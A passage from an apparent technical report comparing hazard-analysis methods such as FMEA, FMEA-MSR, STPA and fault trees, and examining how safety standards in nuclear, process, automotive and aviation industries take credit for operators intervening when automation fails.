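The ratings are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as lengths or costs.

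He also shows that very different faults can get the same score. The three ratings allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, and as many as 24 combinations can share one product. In his example, two faults that each affect about one car in three both score 360. One makes the car unsafe without warning, though the manufacturer has a moderately high chance of catching it during design. The other spoils the car's fit and finish, and design checks cannot catch it.

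The reactor's risk priority number of 72 can come from 24 different combinations of ratings. A trivial fault with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 4 and a detection rating of 9 would get the same number as the burst vessel.

The number also reflects changes in the plant poorly. With the probabilities from the fault tree, it would compare with the burst rate as follows.

| Change to the reactor | Priority number | Bursts a year |
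|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 0.043 |
| An alarm that nobody misses (detection rating 1) | 36 | 0.040 |
| Quench button in the control room, and no penalty for false alarms | 72 | 0.015 |

A manager who used the priority number to show progress would choose a perfect alarm over the redesign, even though the redesign prevents far more bursts. The alarm halves the number but prevents hardly any bursts. The redesign prevents about two-thirds of them, but the number stays the same because the redesign doesn't change the severity of a burst, how often the pump fails, or how easily the operator can detect the failure.

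Wheeler suggests rating each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side in the order severity, occurrence, detection. The burst might be 521 and the trivial fault 125, so sorting the codes puts the burst well ahead. One reader objected that on a longer scale this ranks 811 above 799, although a slightly less severe fault that is common and almost undetectable may well be the bigger risk. The objection seems fair, but many engineers would accept that ranking to keep the deadly faults at the top. However, the code doesn't account for the operator, so the redesigned reactor would still be a 521.

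### A row for the intervention

An analyst can give the intervention its own row. The worksheet here combines the ideas behind the fault tree and the timing and cost calculations, laid out like an FMEA. It does not come from a standard or a published handbook. The first five entries describe the situation the operator faces.

| Column | Entry for the illustrative reactor |
|---|---|
| Automation failure | The controller keeps feeding the reactive ingredient after the cooling fails |
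| Sign given to the operator | An alarm in the control room at minute 2; about one such alarm in ten is real |
| Time available | 8 minutes, of which a typical response takes 6 |
| Intervention offered | Quench the batch from the local panel |
| Cost of intervening | A batch worth 200,000 dollars to the plant; blame for the operator if the alarm was false |

The row then splits, because the intervention can fail in four ways.

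| Way the intervention fails | Effect | Resulting requirement, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: the operator does not pick out the alarm | The vessel bursts | Make this alarm unlike the routine ones |
| Withheld: she waits to see whether the cooling comes back | The vessel bursts | Provide a cheaper first step, such as pausing the feed |
| Late: the quench takes effect at minute 11 | The vessel bursts, possibly with the operator beside it | Let her start the quench from the control room |
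| Ineffective: she stops the quench too soon | The reaction picks up again and the vessel bursts | Show whether the reaction has really stopped |

Writing the effects separately shows differences in the danger to the operator that the ordinary row omits. An operator who misses the alarm or holds back is probably still in the control room when the vessel bursts, but one who acts too late may be standing at the panel next to it. The late intervention is then the most dangerous of the four failures for the operator, and an analyst could reasonably give it a severity of 10.

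The cost entry is the one analysts are most likely to fill in badly. A manager may write "one batch" and leave out the blame, so it would be sensible to ask the operators what they stand to lose. It also helps to give the false alarm its own row, in which the cooling is fine, the operator quenches anyway, and the batch is ruined. Without that row, the table would show no downside to any remedy that makes people readier to intervene.

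New interventions need rows too. Pausing the feed causes little disruption, but the ingredient already in the vessel keeps reacting, so a pause could come in time and still be ineffective. The analyst would have to find out how much unreacted ingredient the vessel usually holds at minute 5 or 6 before relying on a pause.

Like any FMEA row, the extended row covers a single failure, so it can easily miss the network fault that the fault tree included. It is also slow to fill in. For a plant with fifty automation failures, analysts would have to record two hundred ways for an intervention to fail, and when they got tired they would start copying entries from one row to the next. A reasonable compromise is to extend only the rows whose existing controls include a person.

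### The car industry's supplement

Car makers have moved part of the way towards such a row. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. According to ProQual, a training firm, the handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table that gives each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action.

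The handbook also introduced a supplement called FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), which deals with failures while the customer is using the car. VDA (2025) describes it as the seven steps of a design FMEA with extra questions at each step. The team defines the scope, breaks the system into parts, lists the functions, links the possible failures, rates the risks, improves the design and documents the result. In FMEA-MSR, the team also considers real operating conditions and outside systems. It rates frequency during customer use instead of occurrence, and monitoring instead of detection.

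Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* says that a key aim is to find out whether the system or the end user detects a failure and what happens next. Balboena Bregalda lists driver warnings among the functions that the team analyses, together with emergency modes and checks for implausible sensor values. If the monitoring and response work, the team replaces the original effect with a milder one. In the reactor, a successful quench would mean a lost batch instead of a burst vessel. The analysis therefore records the loss caused by intervening, as the severity of the milder effect. But this does not prompt anyone to ask whether the prospect of that loss would deter the operator from intervening.

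To rate monitoring, the team must compare the response time with the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time between a fault and a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A list of corrections to the handbook (AIAG, 2020) fixes an error in this comparison. The first edition called for the worst rating, 10, if monitoring and response did not happen within the fault *handling* time interval. That interval is roughly the time that monitoring and response take, so the team would have been comparing the response time with itself. The corrected text uses the fault tolerant time interval.

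The same list clarifies when a driver's response counts. In the Japanese edition, a monitoring rating of 5 covers cases in which an automated system or the driver can respond to the detected fault in very many operating conditions. The original wording had no time limit, and the correction requires the response to come within the fault tolerant interval. A loud warning that leaves the driver no time to respond should therefore get a 10 in FMEA-MSR. In this respect, FMEA-MSR improves on an ordinary detection rating.

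The rating can decide the priority. In the handbook's table, even an effect with a severity of 9 gets low priority if the failure is very rare and the monitoring is rated 1.

The rule is still awkward to apply to people. It requires only that a person *can* respond, so a driver or operator who is able but reluctant to act seems to meet it. It also refers to operating conditions, while much of the variation in response times comes from differences between people in the same conditions. In the reactor, the typical operator finishes with two minutes to spare, and an analyst who considers only her might argue for a 5. A 5 would be hard to defend, because the intervention fails 43% of the time.

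The interval ends when the hazardous event starts, and *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that engineers rely on subjective judgement to set that point, though they can usually record exactly when the fault began. The interval also differs from the time the operator has to respond. It begins with the fault, two minutes before the reactor operator's alarm sounds. If the analyst treats the burst as the hazardous event, it ends a little after minute 10, when a quench can no longer help. An analyst who compared the operator's six-minute response with an interval of ten and a half minutes would see more than four minutes to spare, when the operator really has two.

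VDA acknowledges that FMEA-MSR also covers only operating states the team already knows about, does not guarantee a complete analysis, and takes a great deal of time and expertise. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering Control* (2022) applies the method to power steering. Quality Training Portal advises that a design without monitoring and response components does not need an FMEA-MSR. That advice makes sense for electronics, but a machine with no alarm, where the only safeguard is a person watching a gauge, would be among the designs that most need an analysis of the intervention.

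### Use errors in medical devices

Makers of medical devices include the user more directly in a use-error FMEA, where each row starts from a step in the user's task instead of a part of the machine. Durivage notes that companies have traditionally used FMEAs to score risks for users, as well as for designs and manufacturing processes.

Hussey and Atchison describe the general procedure for any interactive system. The analyst first writes down the tasks in enough detail to show each physical action, including those for maintenance, emergencies and users' correction of their own mistakes. The analyst then checks each step against a list of error types, works out which errors could cause a hazard, and looks for ways to control them. An interlock might make an error impossible, better feedback might help the user recover from it, and a clearer interface or better training might make it rarer.

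*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes MammoBot, a prototype robot whose two arms hold up patients who lack the strength to keep still for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot support the patient by hand during the exposure because of the radiation. The patient or the radiographer can stop the arms by voice or with a control. A use-error FMEA of MammoBot might contain the step "radiographer stops the arms when the patient is in pain", with rows for a radiographer who does not stop them, stops them too late, or uses the wrong control.

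Such rows deal well with lateness and confusing controls, but reluctance to intervene is harder to capture. Stopping may mean repeating an image or abandoning the session, so a radiographer might hope that the patient can bear it for a few more seconds. The worksheet has room for this as a cause, but the analyst has to think of it. Hussey and Atchison reproduce a list of twelve mechanisms behind operator errors, including misreading a display, taking a shortcut and forgetting a step. None of the twelve is a decision that the consequences of acting are too serious. Their separate list of conditions that affect performance would be a better prompt, since it includes conflicts, rewards and how people perceive risk.

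Stefanakos and colleagues consider FMEA less suited to hazards arising from use, because it concentrates on component failures. That criticism applies much less to an FMEA that starts from the user's tasks. For part of their analysis, they used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which examines how a service or message can deviate from the design. Its guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. The analyst records each deviation's causes and effects, any existing protection and a design recommendation.

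SHARD's table is similar to the extended row, and its guide words separate "late" from "never". But "omission" would still cover both missed and withheld interventions, and the standard columns do not include the time available or the negative consequences of acting. Stefanakos and colleagues found that many of MammoBot's hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstanding what the robot was doing, with no component at fault. An analyst working only from a list of parts would have struggled to find them.

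### Failure modes for each exchange

A more recent paper, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), applies failure modes to the exchanges between a person and a machine. It recommends doing this early in a design, which is what "left shifting" means. The analyst draws the person's activities and the machine's side by side, each as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Wherever an arrow crosses from one side to the other, the analyst applies a list of general failure modes and adapts them to the system. Finally, the analyst traces each failure to its causes and effects.

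Larwood and colleagues provide two sets of questions for finding the failure modes. The first covers the user's intentions, namely whether they are relying on the machine as the designer meant, relying on it where they shouldn't (misuse), abusing it, or ignoring it (disuse). The second covers the machine's output, including how accurate it is, whether a small change in input produces a large change in output, and whether performance declines gradually in unfamiliar conditions.

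The example is a hypothetical AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. This example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and the controller can accept the system's recommendation or use their own plan.

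The analysis lists three failures that can occur when the controller looks at the recommendation: the recommended sequence may keep changing, the controller may not understand it, or understanding it may take too long. Larwood and colleagues trace the second failure to data at the edge of what the system was built for, and to a recommendation that changes with small changes in its input. They suggest that a controller who repeatedly gets incomprehensible advice may stop looking at it. Another may accept it without understanding it, and would then be unable to correct a bad sequence.

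This goes further than the extended row in two ways. It includes the possibility that a slow response may be the machine's fault, because the controller may find the advice hard to read. It also covers how people change after repeated bad experiences, which matters for an operator who has seen nine false alarms out of ten.

Examining each exchange could also reveal problems in the reactor. Suppose the alarm stops as soon as the temperature drops just below its setting. A brief dip during the quench would silence it, and the operator might think the reactor had recovered and stop too soon. Larwood and colleagues discuss the same weakness in a warning light that flips between red and green around a threshold. The usual fix is to make the alarm clear at a lower temperature than the one that sets it off.

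The method has no entry for the time available or for the drawbacks of intervening. Larwood and colleagues mention time as a possible further set of questions, and say that their lists are not exhaustive. They also report no empirical test. The air traffic system is invented, and they do not measure whether analysts who use the method find failures that others miss. Nobody has tested the extended row for the reactor either. A fair trial would give several teams the same design and different worksheets, then compare their predicted failures with those that operators of similar plants had seen.

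## Does STPA find intervention failures that fault trees and FMEA miss?

STPA is meant to find accidents in which every part works as designed. Fault trees and FMEA give analysts little help with these. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy without them. The pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing. They expected the reversers to work as usual and promptly applied high engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

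Leveson developed the accident theory behind STPA at MIT, and Thomas is the critic of fault trees mentioned earlier. Their account of how the method works is authoritative, but their claims about its effectiveness need outside support.

### The four steps

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can be anything that matters to a stakeholder. For the illustrative reactor, the list can include a ruined batch as well as a death or a burst vessel, so the analyst treats an unnecessary quench as a problem from the start. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, so "an uncooled vessel is still taking in reactive feed" becomes "reactive feed must enter the vessel only while the cooling works".

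The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and devices give commands, what they control, and what information they get back. In the reactor, the controller commands the feed and the cooling, the operator commands the quench, and the alarm and temperature readings go to the operator. Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram can make flaws obvious. Here it shows that the operator has no command that pauses the feed and no signal that the quench liquid has reached the vessel. The manager also belongs on the diagram, because setting priorities is a form of control. Including the manager brings the pressure to save batches into the analysis.

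In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind of unsafe control action | The quench command in the illustrative reactor | Type of failed intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not quench while the vessel is uncooled and the feed continues | Missed or withheld |
| Given when harmful | She quenches a batch that is cooling normally | None, since no intervention was needed |
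| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She starts the quench after minute 9, so it takes effect after minute 10 | Late |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She closes the valve while the ingredient is still reacting, or leaves it open until the vessel overflows | Ineffective, if she stops too soon |

The last kind applies only to commands that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas also analyse a flight crew's command to switch off an aircraft's brake controller. The crew might fail to switch it off when the brakes behave abnormally, switch it off when the controller is working normally and they need its anti-skid function, or switch it off before automatic braking has finished. The last kind doesn't apply here because pressing a switch has no duration.

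"Not given" combines missed and withheld interventions, as "omission" does in other methods. Each entry has to describe the actual state of the plant, not the operator's beliefs about it. Inverting the first entry gives the constraint "the operator must quench when the vessel is uncooled and the feed continues", which she is already expected to do. Asking why she might not quench produces more useful requirements.

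In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst writes loss scenarios. A person may give an unsafe command, or fail to give a safe one, because of a poor decision rule, a bad instruction from someone else, or a wrong belief about the process. That belief may come from information that is false, late or missing, or from correct information that the person misreads or ignores. The analyst also looks for reasons the plant might not carry out a correct command, such as the network fault that disabled both quench controls.

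### A scenario in which nothing is broken

Suppose the illustrative reactor's controller starts each batch in a warm-up mode, in which it shuts the coolant valve so that the vessel can reach its working temperature. The feed normally starts only after warm-up ends. An engineer restarts the controller halfway through a batch. It restarts in warm-up mode and shuts the coolant valve, as its specification requires. The feed pump has its own small controller, which keeps its last setting until it receives a new command, also as specified.

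The vessel now has no cooling but is still taking in feed. Two minutes later the alarm sounds. The operator's screen shows "warm-up", no coolant flow and a rising temperature. Both readings are normal during warm-up, and the alarm often sounds then too. The screen doesn't show the feed rate, and in her experience the feed is always off in this mode. She decides that nothing is wrong and goes back to other work.

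A failure of understanding caused this missed intervention. The alarm, valve, pump and both controllers worked as their designers intended.

To find this scenario with STPA, the analyst starts from "the operator does not quench while the vessel is uncooled and the feed continues" and asks what she would have to believe for that to seem reasonable. One answer is that the feed is off, so the analyst looks for anything that could make her believe this while the feed is running.

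A component-by-component FMEA would probably miss this scenario, because a coolant valve that shuts on command has not failed. A fault tree could include it under "cooling lost while feed continues", but the technique would not prompt the analyst to add it. STPA's advantage is therefore that it prompts the analyst to look for such scenarios. The analyst still has to find out that the controller restarts in warm-up mode, and someone who knew that might also find the scenario with an FMEA of the controller's functions.

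Thomas (2018) gives a similar example from cars. Some have a "monostable" gear shifter, which springs back to the same position after each use. The US road safety regulator found that one such shifter gave drivers poor visual and tactile feedback and made them more likely to select the wrong gear. The Audi A8 has a similar shifter, but its software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out. The equivalent in the reactor would be to stop the feed automatically whenever the controller shuts the coolant valve.

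### Modelling the operator's beliefs and goals

Asking what the operator would have to believe is a good start, but it leaves a lot to the analyst's imagination. France notes in *Engineering for humans* (MIT thesis, 2017) that STPA requires analysts to consider how conditions lead to human error but gives them little guidance on why people behave as they do. France and Thomas developed an extension to provide that guidance. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (2016), a set of slides by Green, Vernacchia and colleagues from a project with General Motors, sets out a model of the human controller with three kinds of belief, a process for updating them, and a process for devising control actions. An analyst could use the model to describe the warm-up scenario as follows.

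| Part of the model | The illustrative reactor's operator |
|---|---|
| Belief about the state of the process | The feed is off |
| Belief about how the process behaves | The controller always keeps the feed off during warm-up |
| Belief about the environment | The engineer's restart was routine |
| Updating beliefs | The alarm sounds during most warm-ups, so it doesn't change her mind |
| Devising a control action | She wants to save the batch and sees no reason to quench |

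The second belief is probably the most important, because the first follows from it. A feed-rate display would correct her belief about the feed today, but her belief about how the controller behaves would remain until someone retrained her or changed the controller to match it.

Goals matter when the operator decides on a control action. Her beliefs may all be correct, yet she may still withhold the quench because of what she stands to lose. The extension therefore helps analysts distinguish missed interventions from withheld ones, which the category "not given" does not. To judge whether the potential loss would make her wait, an analyst still needs a comparison of losses like the earlier one.

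*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) applies the extension to the pilots' attempts to recover from a stall on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. It aims to explain why unsafe actions can seem appropriate at the time. France also used the extension to compare four versions of an automated parking system with different levels of automation. The parking study is closer to what a designer needs, because explaining a pilot's mistake after an accident is much easier than predicting it from a design. People who devised the method carried out both demonstrations, so tests by other teams would be more convincing.

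### Does STPA find more in practice?

Leveson and Thomas say that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, supports part of this claim. It covers instrumentation and control in nuclear plants and describes several comparisons.

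In one comparison, a team from MIT and the Japanese space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft that already had a fault tree analysis. STPA covered all the causes in the fault trees and added others, including delayed commands, delayed feedback and mismatches between what a controller assumed and what was true. These kinds of cause matter for interventions. But Leveson, who developed STPA, was one of the researchers, and the second analysis may have benefited from what people learned in the first.

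In another, Song applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada that already had an FMEA. STPA again produced more hazards and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since an analyst can always add unlikely causes.

In a better test by EPRI, analysts applied several methods to a real reactor design without knowing about an accident that had already happened at a plant of that design. Only STPA found a scenario for that accident. The result is impressive, but it covers a single accident, and Teikari takes it from an introduction to STPA. Twelve years ago, he also found few applications of STPA that didn't involve Leveson or her students, though there may be more now.

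The University of Queensland came closer to comparing methods on equal terms. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, ran three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the industry. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, automated longwall coal mining and a remotely operated coal processing plant. Each group tried four methods for about 75 minutes each:

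- HAZID, a facilitated discussion of hazards that most participants already knew
- FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is
- SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), which asks how people might decide what to do
- STPA

Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
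| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

Hassall and colleagues report that all four methods they compared identified similar information. STPA was the hardest to learn. It ranked second for effectiveness, but the scores were so close that the order could easily change in a larger study. Participants liked STPA's control diagram, which made it fairly straightforward to analyse how interactions could go wrong. They found it hard to make FMECA focus on people instead of equipment.

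The study can't show whether STPA finds more, because the ratings measure what participants thought of each method and there was no list of real hazards to check the results against. The post-workshop survey is missing for the haul trucks, and the groups did not have time to complete every analysis. STPA also came last each day, in the middle of the afternoon. Participants had already discussed the same hazards three times by then, which may have helped them or tired them.

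SAfER may have been the most useful of the four for withheld interventions. Its prompts include avoidance (putting a task off) and imitation (copying what others do or what worked before). An operator whose colleagues did nothing during nine false alarms might well copy them. STPA's standard categories would not lead an analyst to that possibility as directly.

Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough and suggest an FMECA based on STPA. The analyst would take each command from the control diagram, list how it could go wrong, and rate the effects and likelihood as in an ordinary FMECA. They propose this for future work, so its value is still unknown.

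### Putting STPA's findings into a fault tree

Another way to combine the methods is to use STPA to find events and a fault tree to show how those events can together cause an accident. *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (Chen, Dinh and colleagues, 2022) does this for a safety display based on the one in the APR1400, a Korean reactor design. The display warns operators when the core may not be getting enough cooling. The accident at the top of the tree is "Operator fails to initiate reactor trip causing reactor damage" (a trip is an emergency shutdown).

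The analysts first built a fault tree for the hardware, with 41 random failures and 26 empty branches for software. They then applied STPA to the software. Because most parts of a display issue no commands, they added a category called unsafe information flow, in which one part sends another a wrong value or none at all. They found 3 unsafe control actions and 25 unsafe information flows and put them in the empty branches. The display has two redundant halves, so they treated any software fault that appeared in both as a common cause. The finished tree contained 43 software events that could each cause the accident alone.

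That number depends heavily on the assumptions. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the design from published documents and assumed that both halves were identical. They left out three other display systems that the operator could consult. They also assumed that the operator fails whenever the display is wrong, and acknowledge that testing this would require a separate human reliability analysis. The tree therefore leaves out cases where the operator doubts a false reading and checks it, or sees a true reading and doesn't act. In one of their worked examples, false readings lead the operator to shut down a healthy reactor, which is the opposite of the accident at the top of the tree.

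The procedure is still useful because STPA supplies causes that the hardware fault tree lacked, and the tree shows which of them would make both halves of the display fail at once. Chen and colleagues point out that STPA alone has no clear procedure for finding such common causes.

They calculated no probabilities, but the illustrative reactor shows how much these could matter. If an engineer restarts the controller mid-batch once in fifty years, the warm-up screen misleads nine operators in ten, and the others quench in time, the scenario causes 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 bursts a year. That is more than the 0.015 a year from ordinary cooling faults in the redesigned plant. An analyst who treated the restart as just another way to lose cooling would multiply 0.02 by the operator's usual failure probability of 0.15 and get 0.003, a sixth of the figure above. The usual probability doesn't apply because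 the restart both creates the hazard and makes the screen look normal.

### Are the probabilities worth having?

STPA produces neither the 0.02 nor the 0.9, and Leveson and Thomas would object to both. They argue that probabilities make sense only for random behavior, and that software and people do not behave randomly. The controller in the warm-up scenario, for example, does the same thing at every restart. They also argue that fault trees and FMEA break a system into parts and assume each part behaves the same alone as it does with the others, whereas many accidents come from how the parts interact.

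This argument is strong when the flaw is cheap to remove. Nobody needs a probability to justify stopping the feed when the coolant valve shuts. The argument is weaker when a company has found two hundred scenarios and can afford to fix twenty. STPA results can be ranked by the losses they lead to, but a missed, withheld or late quench leads to the same burst vessel, so all three would rank equally. The fault tree showed that eliminating late quenches would prevent more bursts than eliminating missed alarms, which STPA could not have shown. The objection about randomness also applies less to response times, which vary measurably from one occasion to the next.

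Critics also say that STPA takes a lot of effort and depends on the analyst. Teikari rates the expertise it requires as high, compared with medium for FMEA and medium to high for fault trees. He warns that even drawing the control structure can be difficult for newcomers, and that inexperienced analysts may need a long time. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA costs much less, unless experts did the analyses behind that claim. But Teikari makes a similar complaint about the older methods, which leave engineers to choose the accidents or think of the failure modes themselves, while STPA gives them some guidance.

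Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst may still miss scenarios. "The operator does not quench" covers the warm-up case, but an analyst could write that entry without thinking of a restart. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, criticises STPA for assuming that people can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. He has an interest in finding a gap because he is proposing his own extension, but the criticism applies at least as much to fault trees and FMEA.

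One advantage of STPA is that analysts can start it early, when they have little more than a list of commands, while Teikari says that fault trees and FMEA work better on finished designs. In the reactor, an engineer could fix the restart behaviour with one line in the specification if someone noticed it early enough.

### Which method to use for which question

| Question about the intervention | Most useful method |
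|---|---|
| Could the operator think that no action is needed although every part works? | STPA with the human-controller extension |
| Could the intervention do harm when nothing is wrong? | STPA |
| Would she hold back even if she understood the problem? | A comparison of what she loses by acting and by waiting, with prompts from SAfER or human reliability analysis |
| Would she act in time? | A comparison of time required with time available |
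| Which part failures rely on her response as a safeguard? | FMEA, with a separate row for the intervention |
| Could one fault defeat several safeguards? | A fault tree, with causes from STPA |
| How often would the intervention fail, and which change would help most? | A fault tree or event tree, with probabilities from human reliability analysis |

The evidence justifies trying STPA on any intervention that depends on a person understanding what the automation is doing, but it is too thin to justify giving up the other methods. For a new plant, it makes sense to start with STPA while the control logic is still easy to change, and to build the fault tree later. A plant that already has a good fault tree could limit STPA to the commands its operators would give in an emergency. In the illustrative reactor, the only such command is the quench, which a small team could probably analyse in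 a day or two.

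## How much do safety standards count on a human response, and has that held up?

Few engineers analyse an intervention as closely as the preceding sections did for the illustrative reactor. In many industries, a standard or regulator lets them assume that a person will respond, provided the design meets certain conditions. Engineers call this taking credit for the response. Taking credit saves money because the plant or vehicle then needs fewer automatic safeguards, or less reliable ones. If the assumption is wrong, those safeguards may be too weak.

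### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have to produce the most evidence. The industry's standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and document the time limits on manual actions. According to a summary on GlobalSpec, an earlier edition set minimum times that a plant's design had to allow before its safety analysis could count on operators to act. Those times were a safety margin, and plants were not supposed to use them to predict how fast operators would respond.

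The NRC's 2007 *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* covers actions taken outside the control room after a fire. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. For example, an action that succeeds in one attempt out of three is feasible but not reliable.

The plant has to demonstrate the action, and it should not pick its most recently trained crew or let the crew prepare. Even a fair demonstration leaves out things that could slow the crew in a real fire, such as smoke, a locked door or a stiff handwheel like the one at Davis-Besse. The NRC therefore expects the plant to have time to spare.

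In 2004, a panel of six experts worked through imagined fires step by step to judge how much spare time would be enough for the human response. They assumed that one sequence of actions took 24 minutes in a demonstration, and estimated that it would take 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. In a harder case, they estimated that a 32-minute demonstration would correspond to 43 to 60 minutes in a real fire. They agreed that a plant could have "high confidence of a low probability of failure" if the time available was at least twice the demonstrated time.

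The panel did not quantify "low", but the earlier lognormal model can. If the typical response takes half the time available, about 4% of responses are late when σ is 0.4, and 0.7% when it is 0.28. This assumes that the demonstration shows how long a typical response takes in an emergency. If real conditions made the typical response 50% longer, the 4% would rise to 24%. Doubling the time is a sensible way to screen out bad designs, but meeting the rule does not establish how reliable a plant's operators are.

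In 2016, the NRC published four-stage guidance for reviewing manual actions in general. The plant first estimates the time available and the time required. A separate group then checks the estimate, the crews perform the action in a full simulator, and the plant monitors whether operators keep up the skill. In the simulator, the crews' average time must be no longer than the estimated time required, and each crew must finish within the time available with a margin. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If the spare time is less than 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely and the plant should use at least two methods to check its estimate. If the crews cannot meet the criteria, the plant has to change its approach and should consider automation.

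Timing every crew is much better than trusting an estimate, but a plant has few crews. If the illustrative reactor has five operators and the company times each once at the local panel, the chance that all five would finish in time is only about one in four, so the test would probably expose the problem. It would be far less useful for confirming that a design is good. Even if all five finished in time, the true chance of a late response could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

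### Process plants

Chemical and oil companies use layer of protection analysis, in which a team lists the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident and gives each one a probability of failing when needed. The usual failure probability for an operator responding to an alarm is 0.1.

To use the 0.1 figure, the team must normally show that the operator will have at least 10 minutes to respond, and many companies require longer. The alarm must not depend on the equipment that failed. The response must be simple and written down, and the plant must train people in it and test the alarm regularly. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, a team claiming a figure much better than 0.1 must build the alarm to the same standard as an automatic shutdown.

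The illustrative reactor would get no credit for operator response, because its operator has only eight minutes. If the alarm sounded two minutes earlier, she would have ten, and the team could assume that she fails one time in ten. But by the fault tree's probabilities, she would fail about one time in three even with the earlier alarm, because it would cut the chance of a late response to 0.10 without making her less likely to miss the alarm or withhold the quench.

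The 0.1 figure has some merit as a convention, since it stops a team from claiming that a tired operator fails only one time in a thousand. But the team doesn't have to consider what the operator might lose by intervening. The ten-minute cutoff is also odd, because a plant that extends its alarm's warning time from eight minutes to ten goes from no credit to full credit, but may gain nothing by extending it further to thirty.

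### Cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, counts on drivers to respond to failures through a rating called controllability. To assign it, engineers estimate what share of drivers, or other people at risk, could avoid harm if a system failed.

| Class | Share who could avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone |
| C1 | At least 99% |
| C2 | At least 90% |
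| C3 | Less than 90% |

The engineer combines this class with the severity of the possible harm and how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. This gives an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. For a failure that could kill in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B.

One accepted way to support a C2 rating is a test in which all 20 drivers cope. That result shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of drivers could cope. A manufacturer would need about 300 drivers and no failures to demonstrate 99% in the same way, so C1 ratings usually rest on expert judgement.

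Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, traces controllability in cars to European research projects of the early 1990s. A later project found that engineers' desk-based ratings of controllability correlated with results from vehicle simulation. The idea works well when a person is driving. If a faulty engine controller delivers too much power, for example, the driver can ease off the accelerator and then brake. Engineers can set a limit the driver should be able to handle, such as no more than 1.5 metres per second squared of unrequested acceleration for longer than one second, and have the software restrict the engine beyond that.

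Automation weakens the case for this approach because the ratings assume a driver who is controlling the car and aware of the road. Monkhouse gives the example of lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it drifts. A driver who needs that help has probably lost track of the situation, and so may cope badly if the function switches itself off. The same driver may be slow to deal with a power steering failure, even though engineers rated that failure as controllable before lane-keeping assistance existed. Monkhouse argues that the industry needs to re-evaluate its risk model. Her replacement method is at the proof-of-concept stage.

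Molloy and McDermid argue in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) that expecting a driver to supervise an automated lane-keeping system is neither reasonable nor ethical. Drivers may be unable to tell that the system has misread the road, or why, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight. Their argument seems right for a car that lets its driver look away.

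UN Regulation 157, the international rule for such systems, does not require the driver to supervise, only to take over when the car issues a request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The slowest driver in the takeover experiment described earlier needed 25.7 seconds, and this car would have begun stopping well before then. To get approval, the manufacturer must show that the car can detect whether the driver is available and can stop itself. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, but the regulation depends on the driver much less than a C1 or C2 rating does.

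### Aircraft

Aircraft makers classify each failure by how bad its effects would be, and the class determines how rare the failure must be. By convention, a "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a "catastrophic" one may happen no more than once in a billion. If a maker assumes that pilots will cope with a failure, it may classify that failure as "major" instead of "catastrophic".

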